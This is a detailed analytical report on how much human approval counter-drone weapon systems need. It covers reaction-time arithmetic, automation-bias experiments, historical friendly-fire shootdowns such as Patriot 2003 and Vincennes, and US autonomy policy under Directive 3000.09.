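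Companies are designing systems to attack so many drones at once that an operator could not approve each engagement at these distances. Skapion, an Israeli-American company, presented a system in October 2026 that it says can attack more than 100 targets at once, either autonomously or under one operator, according to Chip.pl's *100 dronów kontra jeden operator. Twórca Żelaznej Kopuły chce zmienić zasady wojny* (2026). The claim has not yet been publicly confirmed. If 100 drones attacked and the operator had 34 seconds to respond, that would leave a third of a second for each. To allow five seconds for each approval, the sensors would have to detect the drones and tell them apart about 26 kilometres away.

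### When the person is the bottleneck

A common argument for full autonomy is that drones attack at machine speed and people are too slow. The formula can show when this is true by converting approval time into distance. The attack drone flies 250 metres during a five-second approval, so the sensors have to detect it 250 metres farther away.

A fully automatic defence that needs ten seconds for sensing and identification must detect the attack drone at least 1,300 metres away. Requiring one human approval raises that distance to about 1,560 metres. A person therefore has time to approve an engagement with a single drone detected farther away than that, while even the automatic system will launch too late if the drone is detected within 1,300 metres. The approval step changes the outcome only when detection occurs between those two distances. For the small drone, the corresponding range is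 650 to 800 metres.

That range becomes much wider with 20 attack drones and one operator. An automatic system still needs to detect the drones at 1,300 metres, provided it can launch 20 interceptors at once, but a system that waits for the operator to approve each engagement needs to detect them at about 6,300 metres (roughly four miles). If the drones are detected between those distances, the automatic system can engage more of them. The argument for autonomy is therefore much stronger against a large simultaneous attack than against a single fast drone.

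Even in a large attack, the weapon may be slower than the person. A laser or gun has almost no flight time, but it needs time to aim and do damage. If those steps take D seconds, it must start no later than:

(R − m)/v − D

Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that a laser can engage only one target at a time and must stay on it until it is destroyed. Suppose a laser can reach 2,000 metres, needs five seconds to destroy each drone, and takes two seconds to turn to the next. The attack drones are within its reach for 30 seconds before they pass the 500-metre line, so it can destroy four. The operator can approve the first engagement five seconds before the drones come into range, and each of the others before the laser is free, so automating the approvals would not let the laser destroy a fifth drone.

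A cannon that reaches 1,000 metres and needs three seconds per drone could stop three attack drones. The operator would have time to approve six before the first came into range, so requiring approval would not reduce the number stopped. Against the small drones seen late, however, the laser could destroy two by itself but only one if it had to wait for an operator.

Approving early is also risky, because the situation may change before the weapon fires. If a helicopter enters the line of fire after the operator has approved a cannon shot, a person or an automated system has to cancel the approval.

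### One approval for several drones

An operator can save time by approving engagements against a whole group at once. If it takes ten seconds to look over a formation, one person can authorise engagements against all 20 drones in either example. During CURTAIN CALL, a five-day US Africa Command test described by DroneXL (2026), a swarm of defensive drones launched once a human operator had approved the engagement. Army Recognition also reports that software detected the threats and alerted the operator, who kept the authority to engage.

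The person then judges whether everything in the group is hostile, which is harder than judging one track. If each of 20 tracks has a 99% chance of being hostile and the errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one is harmless. At 95%, the chance is 64%. But errors tend to cluster, so the software might be right about the whole group or wrong about most of it. A group approval should list the tracks it covers, because if it covers an area of the screen, a friendly drone that flies into that area becomes a target.

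Some effectors require the operator to approve a group of targets at once. A high-power microwave weapon can disable many small drones with one pulse, so the operator cannot approve an attack on one drone in the beam and spare another beside it. The pulse may also damage friendly electronics.

Palmas suggests giving operators a ranked list of targets, from which a person could approve the top six in one step. This would be quick, but the person would also be accepting the ranking and leaving the lower-ranked drones for later. Grigoraș and Mușat propose letting software choose the weapon, which saves some time on each drone, but the person still has to confirm every target.

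Kaza and colleagues tested a different way to use an operator's time, in which software labels most tracks itself and refers the rest to a person. For each track, the software compares the expected penalty for its own mistakes with the expected penalty for the person's, given how busy that person is. It refers the tracks where a human decision would help most. In their experiment, the penalty was 12 points for missing a hostile object and 8 for a false alarm, so referral was most useful for tracks with about a 40% chance of being hostile. With 14 participants, this method led to lower penalties than referring a fixed number of tracks chosen without looking at the data. In simulations, it reduced the penalty by at least 15%.

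Using this method for weapons would mean engaging some targets that no person had checked. Which targets went unchecked would also depend heavily on the penalties chosen. If the penalty for wrongly engaging an object were 100 points instead of 8, even a track with a 95% chance of being hostile would be worth referring to a person. The method also needs reliable confidence estimates, because the software would not refer a friendly drone that it had labelled hostile with high confidence.

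### When no answer comes

Under any arrangement, a person may not be able to decide on every track in time. Kaza and colleagues had the computer label the undecided objects at random, for convenience. Their results roughly fit a simple model in which a person completes ten objects in two minutes and the computer guesses the rest. Under that model, with 15 objects, the detection rate falls from 87% to 75% and the false-positive rate rises from about 5% to 20%, even though the person is just as accurate on the objects they finish. A counter-drone system needs a better default than a guess, and the forms of control differ most in their default.

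| Form of control | What the person judges | If no answer comes or the operator's link fails | 20 attack drones, one operator | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-target approval | Whether to engage this track now | The system holds fire | Engages 6, all checked | Large attacks; jammed links |
| Group approval | Whether every track in the group is hostile | The system holds fire | Engages 20 after one check of the group | A harmless object in the group |
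| Veto control | Whether to stop an engagement | The system engages | Engages up to 20, with 6 checked | Harmless objects that nobody checks in time |
| Pre-authorised engagement | Whether anything harmless could enter the limits | The system engages within the limits | Engages 20, none checked individually | Unexpected aircraft; outdated limits |

*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coastal defence that cannot launch an interceptor drone without human approval. A radar and a radio receiver must both detect a target, and a camera must then confirm it. In the simulation, confirmation came about 12 seconds after the first sensor detected the intruder. Nearly all of that time was spent waiting for the intruder to come within range of the other sensors.

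The researchers then varied the delay between the camera's first confirmation and the approval. The interceptor launched in all 20 runs at each delay of 0, 5 and 10 seconds, but in none of the 20 runs at 20 seconds. Each confirmation remained valid for ten seconds, and the camera kept the intruder in view for only about 8.5 seconds, so no valid confirmation remained after about 18.5 seconds. A program issued the approvals, so the test did not measure how fast people decide.

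An expiry time prevents a late approval from sending an interceptor after something that has moved or changed. But it also creates a second deadline, which may come before the last useful launch time. Borghoff and colleagues recommend basing the expiry time partly on how long operators need. The simulated intruder flew at six metres per second and moved 60 metres in ten seconds, whereas an attack drone flying at 50 metres per second would move 500 metres. A longer expiry time therefore requires continued tracking, and the operator needs to see how much time remains.

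How long an approval stays valid can also cause problems. In the simulation, an approval lasted 15 seconds, and the system could issue new orders against the same target during that time. An early version treated every order as a new mission and sent both defending drones after one intruder, and they collided. In a separate test, the researchers forged an order to the defending drones, and the software carried it out without approval. A system that holds fire by default therefore also has to check that each launch order follows from an approval.

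Holding fire can be deadly. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. According to the investigation cited by Pettyjohn and Campbell, the radar had detected the drone, but the crew dismissed the track without investigating it, as too far away, too slow, or possibly birds or rubbish. Faster approval would not have helped, because nobody had identified the track as a threat. An automatic system might have engaged the drone, but only if its software had classified it correctly.

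Under veto control, the system engages each target unless the operator objects, but the operator has no more time to look. In the example with 20 attack drones, one person can still check only six tracks before the deadline. Under per-target approval, the other 14 drones get through unless another layer of the defence stops them, whereas under veto control the system engages them unchecked. If one of the 20 tracks is a friendly drone and the operator checks them in random order, there is a 70% chance that the system will engage it before anyone looks. Showing the doubtful tracks first would reduce that chance.

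A single command to stop everything would help if the operator realised the whole picture was wrong, but people can be slow to give it. On the night the USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, almost five minutes passed between the first sign of a mistake and the order to hold fire.

An operator may also be silent because they have no objection, are looking at another track, or have lost the connection. Designers can detect a lost connection by having the operator's console send a regular signal, and can make the system hold fire when the signal stops. An attacker could then disable the defence by jamming that link, so a cable to the launcher is safer than a radio. Links to interceptors already in flight are harder to protect. According to TechSpot, Nordic Air Defence says its K100XR interceptor can switch to a fully autonomous, radio-silent mode where communications are unreliable. An operator's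 veto could not reach the interceptor in that mode.

If the operator does not respond in time, the system could be limited to jamming. This would reduce the harm from a mistake, but it would not stop drones that are immune to jamming.

In 2021 Colonel Pelini, of the Pentagon's former counter-drone office, described systems that might "operate within a set of parameters" against hundreds or thousands of drones (US Department of Defense, *Defense Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*). An officer might set those parameters in advance, for example by permitting engagements for the next 20 minutes, within 1.5 kilometres of a fuel store and below 120 metres, using only interceptors with nets.

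The officer can take minutes or hours over this decision, but has to judge what might enter that airspace rather than what is already there. At the city site in the earlier illustration, which has ten false alarms a day, a 20-minute permission for the whole site would lead to a wrong engagement about one time in seven. The limits on area and height would lower that risk by excluding most aircraft, but a police helicopter might still fly low over the fuel store without warning.

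If the officer's link fails, the system keeps engaging until the permission expires. A short permission is therefore a safeguard that works without communications, as long as the system stops when time runs out and does not renew its own permission. But someone has to renew a shorter permission more often, and if a renewal failed to arrive during a raid, the base would be left undefended.

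## Do human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

An operator who has time to check a track may still approve the wrong one because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. The operator may approve an attack on a helicopter because the screen labels it hostile (an error of commission), or overlook a drone because the screen shows no alarm (an error of omission).

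The opposite error, often called alarm fatigue, is to ignore correct alarms after many false ones. At the city site in the earlier illustration, about 10 of every 12 flagged tracks are harmless. An operator who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 83% of the time but would miss every hostile drone. At Tower 22 in Jordan, the crew dismissed the radar track of the drone that killed three soldiers, although it is unclear whether earlier false alarms were why. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of alarm fatigue among counter-drone crews.

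Suppose the operator at the city site checks each flag and approves both hostile drones. If the operator also rejects nine of the ten false alarms, there is one wrong engagement that day, but if the operator rejects only three, there are seven. The site requires approval for each target in both cases, so the number of wrong engagements depends on how many false alarms its operators reject.

### Patriot, 2003

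The Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Crews can run it in semi-automatic mode, where they approve each target, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless they veto the engagement. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

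The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery interrogated the aircraft's friend-or-foe (IFF) transponder and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. Many counter-drone operators would have less time.

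The software had already used the missing IFF reply to classify the track, so the missing reply was not a second piece of evidence for the label, though it probably seemed to confirm it. The inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace and had to reach their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio.

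The inquiry also found that the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

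Commanders then added a safeguard, which contributed to the second accident. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before any launch. In April, radar interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. But the software was still in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire, and it did. The missile's seeker then found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby, and the pilot died.

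US Central Command gave a somewhat different account, saying that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In both accounts, several people failed to correct the error. If they were relying on the same kind of radar data, their agreement added little evidence that the aircraft was a missile. Hawley's account also suggests that nobody knowingly approved the launch, because the officer's order had an effect he did not intend.

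The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three main shortfalls. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating methods were largely automatic and crews were "trained to trust the system's software", an approach better suited to heavy missile attacks than to the war in which it was used. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

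This trust was particularly dangerous because coalition flights outnumbered the enemy missiles that Patriots engaged by more than 4,000 to 1 (about 41,000 missions to nine missiles). The two wrong engagements amounted to only about one for every 20,000 flights, but they made up 18% of US Patriot engagements.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents at a general's request, traces the crews' behaviour to decisions others had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and to train them through routine drills. The general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that an automated system is in practice fully automatic if its crew lacks the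 training to question it.

### USS Vincennes and Flight PS752

People can also misidentify an aircraft when the software has not labelled it a threat. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that for 3 minutes and 45 seconds, one team in the command centre fought Iranian gunboats while another tried to identify the aircraft. The second team misread its speed, bearing and transponder signals. Investigators found that the airliner had been climbing inside its air corridor, not diving outside it, as officials first said, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

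The Vincennes' Aegis combat system contributed to the confusion. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asked about the airliner by its track number, 4474, and was told that track 4474 was descending at 450 knots. This was correct, but Aegis had by then given that number to a US Navy jet and was following the airliner under another number. The captain was therefore making a decision about the airliner with information about the jet.

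The commander of a nearby ship, the USS Sides, noticed that the aircraft was climbing steadily and giving off none of the radio emissions expected from an F-14, and he correctly judged it to be an airliner. But he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a clearer picture, so he did not pass this on.

*What is Human in Judgment?* presents the Vincennes shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct advice from software. It says that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The official accounts support the narrower claim that correct data were available and the crew misread them. The reused track number also makes it hard to blame the error on people alone.

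An Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 on 8 January 2020, about five minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The unit had recently moved, and its direction system was wrong by 107 degrees, according to the preliminary Iranian report described in AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). The final report put the error at 105 degrees. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, by a Canadian government team, concluded that the airliner therefore probably appeared to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, when it was coming from the airport to the southeast. It also found that the operator had probably failed to notice the error in the six hours since the unit had deployed.

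The Iranian operator who shot down a Ukrainian passenger plane was required to get permission from command before firing. He reported the target as a threat, received no answer and fired anyway, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020). The procedure therefore required operators to hold fire unless command approved the target, but the launcher could fire without that approval.

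Here too, the operator lacked information that others had. *Command and Control Failures* notes that Iran's military coordination centre had cleared the flight's departure and had access to civilian radar and flight data. Studying the display more carefully might not have helped the operator much, because the directions it showed were wrong. A call to someone who knew that an airliner had just taken off could have corrected the mistake.

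### What the operator knows that the classifier does not

An operator who sees only the word "hostile" cannot tell the ten false alarms at the city site from the two hostile drones. Rejecting half the flags at random would prevent five wrong engagements but also let one hostile drone through. Each approved target would still have only a 17% chance of being hostile.

Suppose the operator can instead call an office that keeps a list of permitted flights, and this clears nine of the ten harmless objects and neither of the hostile drones. Two of the three remaining flags are then hostile, so the chance that a remaining flag is hostile rises from 17% to 67%. If the operator only looks again at the picture that misled the classifier, and this clears one harmless object, the chance rises to just 18%.

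Operators help most when they have information that the classifier did not use, such as a flight plan, a telephone call or a second camera at a different angle. The second camera helps least when the object really looks like a hostile drone, for example because it is a permitted drone of the same model. A call is more useful in that case, but it takes longer, and the person who answers has to know about the flight.

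### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how often people change their minds on the advice of software. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with either 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

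Participants changed 23% of their answers. When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed about 20%, those with a moderate amount changed 25%, and those with the most changed 16%. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people trust it more, and greater knowledge may then make them more careful. People changed their answers about three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds differed in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so this result does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

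The participants also did barely better than guessing, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when chance would give 2.5. Someone who cannot identify an aircraft has good reason to take advice, so changing an answer is not always a sign of bias.

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports on the same test, given to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in May 2025. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough for participants to check the advice.

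| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. However, the rates in the table leave out people whose first answer was already wrong. If first answers were right about as often as in the practice rounds, about three in ten of the cadets' final answers would be wrong after wrong advice, and six or seven in ten of the public's. The estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and hid nothing. But it suggests that many of the uncaught errors would come from people who could not identify the aircraft themselves, rather than from excessive trust.

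The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. These figures may greatly overstate algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the count covers only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. If the count includes rounds in which the participant and the software already agreed, people who kept a correct answer would appear to have rejected correct advice.

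### How well cadets and survey respondents represent crews

These experiments are useful for comparing groups but cannot provide an error rate for a counter-drone crew. Cadets have military training and will become officers, but they have not spent years operating an air-defence system. The survey took them a median of 12 minutes, earned them a little course credit, and put nobody in danger. A real operator may watch a quiet screen for hours and then have to act while under attack. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so greater exposure to AI in between may also account for some of the difference.

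Two features of the test probably made automation bias less likely. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a counter-drone console usually shows the software's label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. According to a 2016 review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. A classifier that is almost always right may therefore leave its operators less prepared to notice its mistakes.

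The experiment did not test whether people notice a target when the software raises no alarm. The radar-screen experiment by Kaza and colleagues gave people a heavier workload, but its participants were also members of the public.

No 2025 or 2026 experiment with trained counter-drone or air-defence operators appears to have been published. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The closest evidence from real crews comes from tests of Patriot software upgrades after 2003. Hawley reports that mistakes like those in Iraq still occurred, particularly when a test departed from its script, but he gives no rates.

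### Training, displays and test alarms

After the accidents, the Army added similar incidents to Patriot training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. Hawley considers this an improvement but writes that training remained too short and people left the job before becoming experts. The Defense Science Board had recommended training with "unbriefed surprises", which require crews to think rather than repeat a drill. Training could explain the cadets' better results, but they were not randomly assigned to West Point, so they may have differed in other ways. A proper test would train some crews with surprises and others without, and compare how many false alarms each group rejects.

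Trained people seem able to take a warning about reliability into account. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the source of advice was supposedly well tested and 4.6% when it was supposedly still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7% and 11.4%. A summary table in the same paper gives overall rates about twice as high, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact figures. The warning also described the whole system, while an operator needs to know how doubtful one particular track is. A classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and showing that confidence would make the mistake more persuasive. Explanations can have the same effect if they are too simple or too demanding to follow, according to research cited in the paper.

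The same research found that the most effective designs encourage people to check the software's answer independently. For a counter-drone console, this could mean showing flight plans and a second camera's picture beside the label, or hiding the label until the operator has made a first judgement. The West Point experiment hid the label in this way throughout, so it cannot show how much hiding it helps.

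Another option is to move the approval to someone with more information. After the F/A-18 accident, Patriot units could fire only when the Air Force specifically authorised it. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this. No Patriot launched again during the war, but the arrangement was never tested because no more ballistic missiles came.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of how people assess alerts about cyberattacks on drones, describes two further remedies from earlier research. One is a tutorial that shows people where the software fails, and the other is a forced pause to make them think before they decide. Because a pause takes time, it suits slow or distant targets best.

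Airport X-ray machines sometimes add images of weapons to pictures of real bags to keep screeners alert. A counter-drone system could similarly show operators simulated hostile drones to test for alarm fatigue, and occasionally label a harmless object "hostile" to test for automation bias. An operator who rejected 30 false labels without a mistake would probably have an error rate below 10% on objects like those in the test. At two false labels a day, that test would take 15 days.

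No test of this method with counter-drone crews appears to have been published. An operator might dismiss a real attack as a test. The software would also have to prevent the launch of a real interceptor at a simulated target, while keeping the approval screen realistic enough that operators could not recognise the test.

### When the software alone might make fewer mistakes

A common reply is that a well-tested machine may make fewer mistakes than a tired crew. Hawley partly supports this argument. He doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system for long periods, and he accepts that a saturation attack may require a high level of automation. But he also warns that the software handles unusual or ambiguous situations poorly, which is when it most needs supervision.

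Whether the operator helps depends on how often they reject both false flags and correct ones. Suppose an operator rejects 90% of false flags and 5% of correct ones. The table uses the earlier figures for an interceptor with an explosive charge, which prevents damage of 7 if the target is hostile and does harm of 20 if it is not.

| | City site, one day | Battlefield raid | Same raid with friendly drones |
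|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 2 | 198 | 198 |
| False flags | 10 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Harm the operator prevents | 180 | 5 | 180 |
| Extra damage from rejected correct flags | 0.7 | 69 | 69 |

In the city, the operator prevents far more harm than they cause by rejecting correct flags. In the raid with almost no false flags, the defence would do better without the operator, even with plenty of time for each check. When friendly drones are in the air, the operator is useful again. Whether the operator helps therefore depends on the airspace, and a claim that software outperforms people needs to specify which airspace it covers.

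Researchers could test the claim by running the software at working sites, without connecting it to any weapon, and recording which tracks it would have engaged. Crews would judge the same tracks with their usual information, some at the start of a shift and some at the end. After establishing what each object was, the researchers could compare wrong engagements and missed drones for the software alone, the crew alone and the crew using the software.

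By the usual statistical standards, a test would need about 23,500 harmless tracks per group to distinguish an error rate of one in 1,000 from a rate of two in 1,000. At five seconds per track, operators would need about 33 hours to check one group. Finding out what thousands of objects really were would be harder. The test would also need situations that neither the crew nor the software had seen before, such as a transponder that fails without warning or a radar that points in the wrong direction.

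## What do laws and policies require?

No published American law or Pentagon-wide policy appears to require a person to approve each engagement by a counter-drone system. Weapons policy governs how much a weapon may do by itself, aviation and criminal law determine who may bring down a drone in peacetime, and humanitarian law limits attacks in war. All of them leave many decisions to commanders, and most rules about drones do not mention software that selects its own targets.

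### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so a system under veto control counts as autonomous even while someone is watching it.

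A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify objects, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer the weapon toward them. A specific group could be a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An officer who permits engagements against any Shahed has chosen a type of aircraft, and so has not selected a target in the directive's sense.

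The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or group for engagement, which does not include choosing the weapon. Grigoraș and Mușat propose that a person confirm the object and software pick the weapon, so their system would be semi-autonomous under the directive. The software could choose between a jammer and an explosive interceptor without moving the system into the stricter category.

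An interceptor that locks on after launch can also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the only targets in its seeker's view are the ones an operator selected. The directive gives no figure for that probability. Over open sea, it may be close to 100%. If a radar position can be wrong by 300 metres and several drones are flying nearby, no procedure at launch can make the probability high, and the interceptor would need another check in flight.

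Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for every weapon in either category. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require the judgement to come at the moment of firing, so a commander who set the area, period and target type hours earlier could argue that this was enough.

Some of the detailed requirements would affect designers more. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. An interceptor that keeps flying after losing its target, as the one in the Delft flights did, would need limits on how long and how far it continues. Testers must use realistic conditions and opponents who adapt. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system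 performs.

### What the Pentagon exempts from senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. Before development begins, the officials check, among other things, that the design and the way soldiers will use it account for risks to objects that are not targets. The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from this review. One is any purely semi-autonomous weapon, and another is a supervised autonomous weapon that defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment. The other two matter most for counter-drone systems at bases:

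- **Supervised local defence.** An operator-supervised autonomous weapon may select and engage materiel (equipment) to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks. It must be defending an installation with personnel, or a platform, such as a ship, with personnel on board. It need not stand at the installation it defends, as long as it belongs to a networked defence.
- **Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.** This exemption does not require an operator to supervise the weapon.

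Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, and they have to meet the standard of human judgement. Officials are also supposed to document why an exemption applies.

The table shows how the forms of control fit these categories.

| Form of control | Category | Senior review for an explosive interceptor defending a staffed base |
|---|---|---|
| Per-target approval | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
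| Approval of a listed group of tracks | Semi-autonomous, if the list covers one discrete group | Not required |
| Veto control | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Not required against equipment in a time-critical or saturation attack |
| Pre-authorised engagement | Autonomous; supervised only if an operator can still intervene | Required if no operator can intervene |

An "operator-supervised" system is designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The operator does not have to look at every target. In the earlier example, one person could check six of 20 attack drones before the deadline, and the directive sets no ratio of operators to targets that would rule this out. An interceptor that nobody can recall once its radio link fails is a harder case, because its designers would have to show that the operator could still have intervened before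 the damage was done.

The exemption for local defence also covers only time-critical or saturation attacks, and a quadcopter hovering over a fence to take pictures is not carrying out either. A weapon that would ram such drones on its own would therefore need senior review, while a jammer that disrupted them on its own would probably not. Lasers are harder to classify, because the directive defines neither "kinetic" nor "non-lethal". A laser fires no projectile, but it can burn through an airframe and cause the aircraft to fall on people below.

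Both exemptions also depend on the intended target. The Patriot battery that killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003 was there to stop ballistic missiles, a role that closely fits the description of supervised local defence. Under the current wording, the senior officials who examine risks to non-targets would not have to review such a system.

Few weapons seem to have needed the review. A Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo it as of March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A measure catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project that tracks AI legislation, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

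The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a report published on 14 October 2026. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Those principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules, and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the survey does not show that any counter-drone system breaches Directive 3000.09. The directive does, however, require weapons to be monitored after fielding.

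### A new doctrine and an overdue update

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue it and required yearly reviews after that to keep up with AI. The deadline was in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text.

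The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which the armed forces decide what to attack. It approved the new version in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document for a June story that NDTV republished. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", and a chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a move from per-target approval toward veto control, or toward even less human control, since a person who monitors a system may lack the time or means to stop it. The chapter also raises the possibility that the speed of war and adversaries' progress will require completely autonomous systems.

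When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the Phalanx gun already selects and fires at targets in automatic mode. The official's statement is true of Phalanx only if its decades-old software does not count as AI, or if switching on automatic mode counts as the critical decision.

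The doctrine's effect on counter-drone units is uncertain, because air defence has its own doctrine and rules of engagement. The document also warns against relying too much on AI and leaves commanders responsible for complying with the law of war and the rules of engagement. It says clear ethical guidelines are needed but does not provide them.

Congress may define human judgement more closely. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would write the review process into law and require autonomous weapons to have:

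- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an engagement
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- monitoring data for the people in control
- records of how the system selected its targets

Manual control would be of little use when an interceptor is two seconds from impact, but records of target selection would help investigators find out whether a person or the software made a mistake. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could provide the missing evidence on how often approval steps work.

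The Senate committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technologies. The House committee's version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. Liang considers it uncertain whether the Senate text will get through Congress. The Pentagon office that would have to test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the Pentagon's existing definitions and points to the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. For counter-drone systems, a new general definition would settle less than a revision that explicitly covered the choice of effector or stated how much time an operator must have to intervene.

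### Who may bring down a drone in peacetime

In the United States, a drone is legally an aircraft, and damaging or destroying one can be a federal crime. Jamming a drone's control link or intercepting its signals can break other laws. Congress has therefore made exceptions for certain agencies.

Section 130i of title 10 of the US Code, the exception for the armed forces, lets the Secretary of War authorise service members and civilian employees with security duties to act against drones that threaten certain facilities and assets. They may track a drone and intercept its signals, warn its operator, take control of it, confiscate it, or use reasonable force to disable or destroy it. The department must coordinate with aviation authorities when its actions might affect air safety. Agencies disagreed about that risk in the dispute over the laser at El Paso.

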